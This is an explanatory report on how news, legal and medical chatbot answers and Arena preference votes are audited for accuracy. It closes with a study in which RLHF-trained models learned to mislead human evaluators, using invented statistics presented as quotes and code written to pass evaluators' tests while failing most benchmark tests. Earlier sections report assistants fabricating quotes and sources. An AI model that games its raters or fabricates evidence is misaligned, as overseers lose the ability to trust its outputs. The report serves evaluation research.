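Professionals who audit assistants in their own field often have knowledge that general raters lack, and they test products that people already use. In one of the largest such audits, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The BBC led the audit, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, coordinated it and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025).

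### How journalists tested news answers

Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had published something about, without considering difficulty. Broadcasters began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own sources where possible. Those that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks while collecting the answers.

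The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions, each put to four assistants, for 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, failed attempts and absent journalists reduced this to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked questions about local news, which added 353 answers and brought the total to 3,062. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), therefore mentions more than 3,000 answers, but the main percentages are based on the 2,709.

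The 271 journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts are right, with a separate question on whether direct quotes match their source.
- **Sourcing:** whether the cited sources support the claims.
- **Opinion:** whether the answer makes clear what is fact and what is somebody's opinion.
- **Editorialising:** whether the answer adds a point of view and attributes it to the broadcaster whose content it used.
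- **Context:** whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

For each criterion, journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

The organisers hid the assistants' names, but journalists who regularly used ChatGPT or Perplexity may have recognised their answers. Several broadcasters described these answers as longer and more heavily formatted than the others.

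A single journalist rated each answer. The broadcaster's project team then checked whether every significant issue was clearly evidenced and correctly classified, and the central team checked again. These checks should have removed some false alarms, but they were much less likely to find errors that the journalist had overlooked. The medical labelling studies found that single raters overlook many errors. Some journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

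### What the 45% is made of

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems affected 31%, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%. The accuracy figure combines factual errors with inaccurate quotes, but the EBU also published the underlying counts, so the two can be separated.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotes (answers with quotes only) |
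|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% |

Gemini accounted for 57% of the significant sourcing problems in the study but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%. The averages weight the four assistants equally, regardless of how many people use each one, so 45% is not a typical user's chance of getting an answer with a significant issue.

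The sourcing category is also broad, covering both citations that don't support the claim and answers with no direct source. An accurate answer without a link could therefore count as having a significant issue. The ratings don't fully support the press release's headline that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time.

The accuracy figure is closer to a measure of false statements, and many of the errors are easy to verify. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. Other errors are fabrications. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity supplied two quotes that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else, and altered a third quote, from the leader of the workers' union.

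The rate of significant issues varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A different set of 30 ordinary questions could have given a much higher or lower overall rate.

Journalists did not rate overconfidence separately, so the evidence on it consists of examples. When the Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. The EBU also cites the low refusal rate, 17 out of 3,113 questions, as a sign of overconfidence. This evidence is weaker because the organisers chose questions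 on which broadcasters had published answers.

### Has it improved since?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its results can be compared over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. By a rough calculation, that drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is only about one and a half times its standard error and may be noise.

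Two changes in method complicate the comparison. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which may have hidden some of the progress. But the second round's organisers had to finalise their questions further in advance, so they probably included fewer developing stories, which assistants handle badly. That would have made the later results look better.

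The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. When the EBU called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. Those figures describe products from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced the underlying models.

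Broadcasters also have a stake in the findings. The EBU argues that assistants may be drawing readers away from publishers, and it wants publishers to have more control over how assistants use their content. The journalists often judged how an assistant had treated their own employer's work. This hardly matters for a question like who the pope is, but it matters more for context and editorialising, where a journalist has to decide how much detail is enough or whether a phrase implies a point of view. Independent raters could test for bias by judging a sample of the same answers, including some that the journalists had passed.

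### Real cases cited for the wrong point

A lawyer's citation has to lead to a real case that supports the argument. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three research tools sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The vendors had presented this design as a way to avoid hallucinations, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

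The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general legal research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before running them, except one they had already tried, so they could not keep only the questions that made the tools fail.

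The auditors coded each answer for correctness, then coded whether the citations in each correct answer supported it. Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Code | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
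| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues count a real case cited for the wrong point as a hallucination, even if the answer is true. They argue that this error may be more dangerous than an invented case. A lawyer who searches for an invented case will find nothing, but one who looks up a real case, such as *Miranda*, has to read it to see that it is irrelevant.

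Whether an answer is correct also depends on the current state of the law. Lexis+ AI described a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as if it still applied, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, even though *Lopez* had overturned it. An automated check based only on matching words might pass such a citation, since both cases discuss the same rule.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
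|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate in this table, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer than Lexis+ AI's, averaging 350 words compared with 219, so they had more room for a mistake, and one mistake was enough to fail the whole answer.

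Access to the right documents did not prevent errors. Reasoning mistakes contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the search results looked relevant. One answer included the false statement that the US Supreme Court had established a rule about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*. The court had decided the opposite. For Lexis+ AI, the most common contributing cause was a search that failed to find the best sources.

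GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three assistants. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4 was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

### How far the legal results reach

One of three labellers with legal expertise graded each answer. A fourth, working only from the written criteria, independently labelled a random sample of 48 and agreed with the first grade on 85% (a kappa of 0.77). The researchers later rechecked every answer coded as hallucinated, and the results barely changed. Like the broadcasters, they focused their checking on reported problems, so they may have missed errors in answers marked accurate. They do not mention hiding the tools' names from the graders.

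Magesh and colleagues used deliberately hard questions, and they say their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday work. But they were testing whether the tools had eliminated hallucinations, as some of the marketing suggested, and a few dozen clear failures are enough to reject that claim.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this narrower reading, a citation passes if the link leads to a real document. This standard can miss false claims about real cases. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that a different judge had written. The citation would pass even though the answer attributed the opinion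 to Wilgarten.

Thomson Reuters executives used the term "hallucination" inconsistently. One appeared to use it only for cases, statutes or regulations that do not exist, while another defined it as a plausible but completely false response. The company turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool during the first round of tests. It granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers tested the tool in late May 2024. Independent auditors need a vendor's permission to test a closed product, and a vendor that expects a bad result has a reason to refuse.

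### Physicians and medical advice

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues tested general chatbots on questions that patients type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They selected 222 questions asking for advice on diagnosis or treatment, divided almost equally among internal medicine, women's health and children's health. Between September and December 2024, they entered each question into the public websites of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama and collected 888 answers.

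Licensed physicians (the paper gives their number as both 15 and 16) rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. They then tagged the reasons, such as unsafe advice, false or outdated content, missing information, failure to ask necessary questions, or poor writing.

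| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude and GPT-4o | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (15 answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% | 3.38 |

Much of the danger does not show up in the average scores. GPT-4o scored only slightly below Claude, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, physicians marked more than twice as many of GPT-4o's answers unsafe as Claude's, a statistically significant difference.

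"Problematic" covers much more than false statements. In one clearly false answer, Gemini said that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. But the most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. GPT-4o lost marks for its advice on a child who had swallowed a penny because it never checked that the object was a penny and not something like a button battery. Every statement in such an answer can be true, so a fact-checker would probably have passed it, but the answer assumes more certainty about the situation than the question allows.

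For each question, one physician judged all four chatbots' answers in random order. A strict physician would therefore have marked all four down, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. The overall rates are less reliable because no second physician judged the answers. For example, one physician objected to Llama's suggestion to eat 500–750 fewer calories a day to lose weight, because that could be too large a cut for some women and children. Another physician might have accepted it as ordinary advice for most adults.

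Draelos and colleagues also estimate that a 5% unsafe rate would mean over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. This could be much too low, because they multiply the rate by 43 million questions but elsewhere give 43 million as the number of patients who ask at least one question a month. It could also be too high, because they excluded questions that merely asked for information, on the grounds that advice was more likely to cause harm. They also suggest that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they did not test any physicians.

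Other medical audits give different rates, partly because they count different things. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, an exercise to uncover weaknesses in ChatGPT, reviewers judged 20% of 1,504 answers inappropriate. About half of those, or roughly 10% of all answers, contained hallucinations.

Studies of newer models still disagree. In *How appropriate are ChatGPT-5's answers to acne questions?*, most of the dermatologists on a panel approved two-thirds of the answers, while earlier dermatology work on a GPT-5 version of ChatGPT had reported 88%. The acne study's authors suggest that the lower figure could be due to its use of Turkish, its questions about details of diagnosis and treatment, and its strict panel.

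High agreement between reviewers doesn't show which standard is right. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers of 150 chatbot answers about mouth ulcers agreed closely on safety (kappa = 0.855) and rated 83–93% of answers as safe, depending on the chatbot.

The companies have said little about such findings. When The Nightly covered separate research by Nicholas Tiller in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, OpenAI and Google declined to comment. Anthropic replied that Claude is trained to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions, and that its policy requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision in patient care. That review requirement may work in a hospital, but a parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish baby at night usually has no professional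 to check the answer.

### Invented sources and false credentials

Audits of whole answers can find invented sources without measuring how common they are. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the news audit, lists "hallucinated sources or links" as a separate fault. In one answer about Turkey and the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor any official EU policy of that name exists. But the journalists' form had only one rating for sourcing, so invented, irrelevant and missing links could all count toward the audit's 31% figure for sourcing problems.

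The legal audit has a similar limitation. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and the audit counted this as a hallucination, the same category it used for misread cases. To measure how often a product invents sources, auditors would have to record separately whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim, as Fan and colleagues did for research questions.

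False claims to hold a professional licence would be even harder to find in the published results. The toolkit describes 38 kinds of fault, but none is specific to a chatbot presenting itself as a doctor or lawyer. In the audit by Draelos and colleagues, a physician who noticed such a claim could have tagged it as false content, but that tag also covers wrong doses and outdated treatments. To measure the rate of false credentials, an auditor needs a separate question on the form and prompts that give the chatbot a reason to state its qualifications.

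## User votes: what people prefer and whether it is true

Arena, one of the best-known public rankings of language models, has no rating form, unlike the professional audits. Visitors to its website put the same question to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. By February 2026 it had collected more than five million votes. Since July 2026 it has also offered a ranking based on whether the answers are true, which makes it possible to compare users' preferences with accuracy.

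### How a vote works

The user can type any prompt, and two models answer it anonymously, side by side. The user can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting before deciding. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. This stops people from voting for a model because they already trust its brand.

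In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they asked users to compare answers because it would be hard to get so many different people to apply the same scoring scale. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to rank models from the votes. Each model gets a single score for all its answers, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

As in other preference votes, users don't have to check facts. Arena's *How It Works* tells them to "decide which answer best fits your needs".

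### Length, citations and formatting

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes on models that can search the web and cite what they find. In seven weeks in the spring of 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. To find out which features of an answer go with winning, they added those features to the vote model. For one feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g × d)))

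Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two models, d is the difference in the feature between their answers, and g is the feature's coefficient. If g is positive, the answer with more of the feature wins more often than the models' scores alone would predict. Miroyan and colleagues rescaled the differences, so one unit of d is not one word or one citation.

| Feature | Coefficient (g) | Chance of beating an equally strong model when d = 1 |
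|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning the vote almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no statistically significant association with the vote. Voters may be counting citations without opening them, but the analysis is correlational and can't prove this. Answers with more cited claims are usually longer, for example, and may be better in other ways.

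An automated pipeline labelled citation support for only about 800 conversations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Experts checked a subset. The pipeline had no label for partial support, and some of the "irrelevant" citations led to loosely related pages, or to pages from which the answering model had inferred slightly too much. A voter who opened one of these might reasonably have found it useful. A better test would show people the same answer with either supporting or irrelevant citations.

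Length mattered less for requests to look up a fact, which made up about a fifth of the total. Its coefficient for these requests was 0.156, less than half the overall figure.

Answers with more formatting also tend to win more votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a similar model to votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. When the model included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text went with 20% higher odds of winning. When they added length and language features such as vocabulary variety, the figure fell to 11% on the same votes. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, so the first estimate partly measured length.

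Both sites can use such coefficients to adjust their rankings for style. They estimate how much length and formatting contribute to the votes, then rank the models on what remains, without checking whether the answers are true. On Compar:IA, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusted rankings agreed better with independent tests of capability. Bold text may sway voters, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, and the votes alone can't separate these explanations.

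### How often the more accurate answer wins

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of Arena's comparisons, called "battles", between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they had to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the users on 73–83% of battles and with each other on about 79–89%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

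The students also favoured the stronger model more often than users did. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama 2 13B 81% of the time according to users and 87–89% of the time according to the students. Users' mistakes made the models look closer than they were, but did not change which one won more often.

In a sample of 100 Search Arena battles, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These figures don't measure factual accuracy directly, because two people can agree on the facts and still prefer different answers.

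Mathematics allows a more direct test. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, took maths questions with definite answers from Arena's 2025 data. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the responses, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed. In the 23% of these where one response was right and the other wrong, users chose the right one 74% of the time.

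That is well above chance, but users got some questions wrong that they could have checked with a calculator, such as those about discounts and taxes. Some of the remaining 26% may have been ties, and the two AI markers may sometimes have made the same mistake. When both responses were right, users still picked a winner 56% of the time, so they must have based those votes on other qualities.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied 128,317 English-language battles across all subjects. They had a language model score the accuracy of both answers in each battle from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and style each related to the vote. Accuracy had the largest effect, mainly because users rejected very inaccurate answers. The table gives their estimates for a user with average tastes when the two answers are otherwise alike.

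| First answer | Second answer | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | Shorter | 60% |

Extra length can therefore outweigh a moderate loss of accuracy. By these estimates, an answer that scored 7 and was one standard deviation longer would beat a perfect answer slightly more than half the time.

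The accuracy scores are rough, however. The scorer had only the prompt and the answer, so it may have missed invented details that a search would have exposed. Random scoring errors would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

The same study adds to the limited evidence that people mark down hedged answers. With accuracy and other features held equal, an answer with tentative hedging beat one without it about 47.5% of the time. Wording that Fradkin and colleagues class as "assertive hedging" didn't help either, with a win rate of about 49%. Both effects are small compared with the effect of length.

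Some critics think the votes are much worse than this. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reports that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it analysed. In one example, a user preferred an answer that wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The pans have areas of about 64 and 117 square inches.

But Surge AI does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it treated ties. It also presents every disagreement as an error by the voter. Without ties, coin tosses would produce about 50% disagreement, so Surge AI's figure of 52% implies that the votes carry no information. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement rates of 68–83% in the two studies that describe their methods. Surge AI's examples show that users sometimes reward false answers, but its figure is not a reliable estimate of how often they do. Arena,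 like Surge AI, has a commercial interest, because it sells evaluations based on human feedback to model developers.

### Adding a fact-check to the ranking

Arena acknowledges that votes may miss factual errors because checking claims by hand is slow. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. It works in five steps:

1. Arena selects battles at random and extracts the atomic claims from both answers. It keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The US president's age qualifies, but whether he is doing a good job does not.
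2. Search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true.
3. Arena calibrates these probabilities against a set of verified annotations.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. It fits one set of model scores to the votes and the fact-checks together. The fact-checks have a default weight of 25%.

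The result in step 4 is a "soft win", a number between 0 and 1. Arena obtains it by applying an S-shaped function to the gap between the averages, with a fixed "temperature" that controls how quickly a gap becomes a clear win. In symbols, this amounts to

y = 1/(1 + exp(−(m_A − m_B)/T))

where m_A and m_B are the two averages and T is the temperature. Arena sets T so that the soft wins vary as much as the users' votes do.

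Suppose a user asks about the discovery of penicillin (all the numbers here are invented). Answer A makes two claims, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, so its average is 0.96. Answer B makes six claims. Five are true and have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, but the sixth cites a non-existent paper by Dr Tennick and gets 0.06, so B's average is 0.81. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by a temperature of 0.15 gives 1, so y is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A therefore receives 0.73 of a win and B receives 0.27.

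Now suppose the user voted for B, perhaps because it cited a paper. To combine the two results, Arena chooses the model scores that minimise

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

plus a small term that discourages extreme scores. L_votes and L_facts measure how badly the scores predict the votes and the fact-checks, and w is the factuality weight. If this battle counted equally in both, the effect would be the same as recording 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.73, or about 0.18 of a win for A. The user's vote still dominates this battle, and a popular model drops in the ranking only if it does badly on facts across many battles.

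Extra true claims dilute the effect of a fabrication, as they do with error rates per claim. If B added six more true claims with an average probability of 0.96, its overall average would rise to 0.885 and its share of the win would rise from 0.27 to 0.38.

### Why abstaining carries no factual penalty

Some answers contain nothing to check, so Arena needs a rule for each combination.

| Checkable claims | Result on the factuality side |
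|---|---|
| In both answers | Soft win for the higher average |
| In one answer, and true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, and false on the whole | Loss for that answer |
| In neither answer | None, but the user's vote still counts |

Arena never penalises abstaining on this side because it wants to measure only the harm done by confident false statements. A model that says "I don't know" does no such harm, and users can vote against it if they find it unhelpful.

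When a model's opponent abstains, the model can't gain on factuality by answering, because even a perfect answer only ties. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, by contrast, a correct answer always scores more than declining. Arena uses votes to reward useful answers, so its factuality scores alone would rank models poorly.

The fact-check also misses some fabrications. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* gives the example of a model's claim to have run all the tests when it ran none, a claim that a web search can't check. A chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist could go undetected for the same reason. The score is an average of truth probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the model's wording was too confident.

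### What two million claims showed

Arena had labelled more than two million claims by the time it launched the ranking. It estimates that 87% of the claims in Text Arena, its general section, were true, compared with 89% in Search Arena.

Search Arena's answers averaged about one false claim each, compared with 0.65 in Text Arena, despite Search Arena's higher percentage. This is because they averaged nearly ten checkable claims each, while Text Arena's averaged five. The two sections attract different questions, so the figures don't show how web search affects accuracy.

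All these percentages depend on the search agents and on the annotations used to calibrate them. If the annotators missed subtle errors, as the first raters of medical answers did, the calibrated probabilities would be too high.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. Most of the models users liked best fell relative to other models as the factuality weight increased. Some of this is expected, because models that lead on one measure usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it. As the weight increased, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models tended to fall or stay level.

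The weak correlation is compatible with the finding of Fradkin and colleagues that accuracy affects votes more than any other feature, because they compared individual answers while Arena compared whole models. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was among answers from the same model. Users can therefore favour the more accurate answer in many battles even if the most accurate model doesn't rank first. The two also measured accuracy differently, with Fradkin and colleagues scoring each answer as a whole and Arena averaging over its checkable claims.

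### What a fact-check can't measure

Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. An expert who disagrees with a vote may have misunderstood the request. Someone who asks about penicillin might want a sentence for a child's homework or a page for a lecture, and both answers could be true.

People also differ in what they like. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but that 42% of users would rather have the same answer without one. Fact-checking can't settle a difference in taste, so votes are a sensible way to measure this kind of quality.

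A fully truthful answer can also be useless, since a model can most easily avoid false claims by making none. Arena therefore argues against ranking models on factuality alone. It suggests that people would prefer a very helpful answer that is 90% true to one that is 100% true but contains very little information, unless the stakes are extremely high.

For restaurant suggestions, that is probably right. But the first answer is better only if the false tenth is harmless or the reader can recognise it. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may be unable to tell which part is false.

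## Training experiments: what models learn from rater approval

Developers also train models on people's judgements. If raters miss a falsehood that makes an answer more appealing, the answer gets a higher reward, and training makes similar falsehoods more likely. The strength of this effect depends on how often raters notice such falsehoods and how much they mark the answer down when they do.

### When an invented detail pays

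Suppose a rater detects an invented detail with probability d. If the rater misses it, the detail raises the answer's reward by b, perhaps because a named source makes the answer look well researched. If the rater catches it, the reward falls by c. On average, inventing the detail pays when

(1 − d)b > dc

Cecil and Freedman's first raters individually found about 21% of the errors in medical answers. At that detection rate (d = 0.21), a model gains on average from inventing claims when 0.79b > 0.21c, where b is the gain from an undetected invention and c is the penalty for a detected one. The penalty must therefore exceed about 3.8 times the gain to deter invention. This is only an illustration, because b and c are hypothetical and other raters will catch more or fewer errors.

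The required penalty rises quickly as the detection rate falls. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught at most 9% of the faulty assertive answers. At that rate, the penalty would have to be about ten times the gain. If three raters each caught 21% independently and one flag was enough, the detection rate d would be about 0.51, and the penalty would need to be about the same as the gain.

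In a preference vote, the largest penalty for an invented detail is losing the comparison. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of winning without the detail, a 70% chance if the rater misses the invention, and no chance if the rater catches it. If the rater has a 21% chance of catching it (d = 0.21), adding the detail raises the answer's overall chance of winning from 50% to 55% (0.79 × 0.70). If the unnoticed detail raised the chance only to 60%, adding it would lower the overall chance to 47%.

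Some falsehoods are easier to catch than others. Suppose a falsehood raises the reward by b when raters miss it and lowers it by 2b when they catch it. An obvious fabrication that raters catch 80% of the time then changes the reward by an average of 0.2b − 0.8 × 2b, or −1.4b. A subtle one that they catch 10% of the time changes it by an average of 0.9b − 0.1 × 2b, or +0.7b. Training on these rewards would remove the obvious fabrications and encourage the subtle ones, even if the model had no intention to deceive.

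### Does approval rise faster than accuracy?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect by having people judge a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. They used two tasks:

- **Reading:** the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens on average, from a dataset called QuALITY. It chose between one correct and one wrong answer and wrote an argument for its choice.
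- **Programming:** the model wrote Python programs for problems from a benchmark called APPS. A program was correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

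The 35 people who judged the reading answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage but had three minutes per question, which is too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

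| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False acceptance rate, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, although the models had become barely more accurate. The false acceptance rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Readers of the trained models' arguments accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

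If a wrong answer is comparable to an invented detail, the first row also shows how training can weaken deterrence. Readers rejected 59.0% of the wrong answers before training and 34.9% afterwards. The penalty for a rejected wrong answer needed to deter the model therefore rose from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the gain from an accepted one.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the model's outputs after it was trained.

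The outputs suggest why. The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but its inventions before training were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In an answer about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with invented statistics formatted as quotations from the passage. The evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

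Evaluators typically tried three to five tests, and the trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed all of them. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one comparison, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's more readable program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

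Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

The reading experiment, however, gave the models little opportunity to learn the right answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In terms of the earlier calculation, their chance of detecting a plausible invention was close to zero.

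The model writing the answers usually couldn't find the right one either, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to determine the answer. That estimate depends on an automated grader, but GPT-4o chose the right answer 92–95% of the time with the full story, so it could probably identify what was missing.

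When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repaired the setup for the Arena reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the model argue before choosing an answer. The reward model's prompt also marked which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

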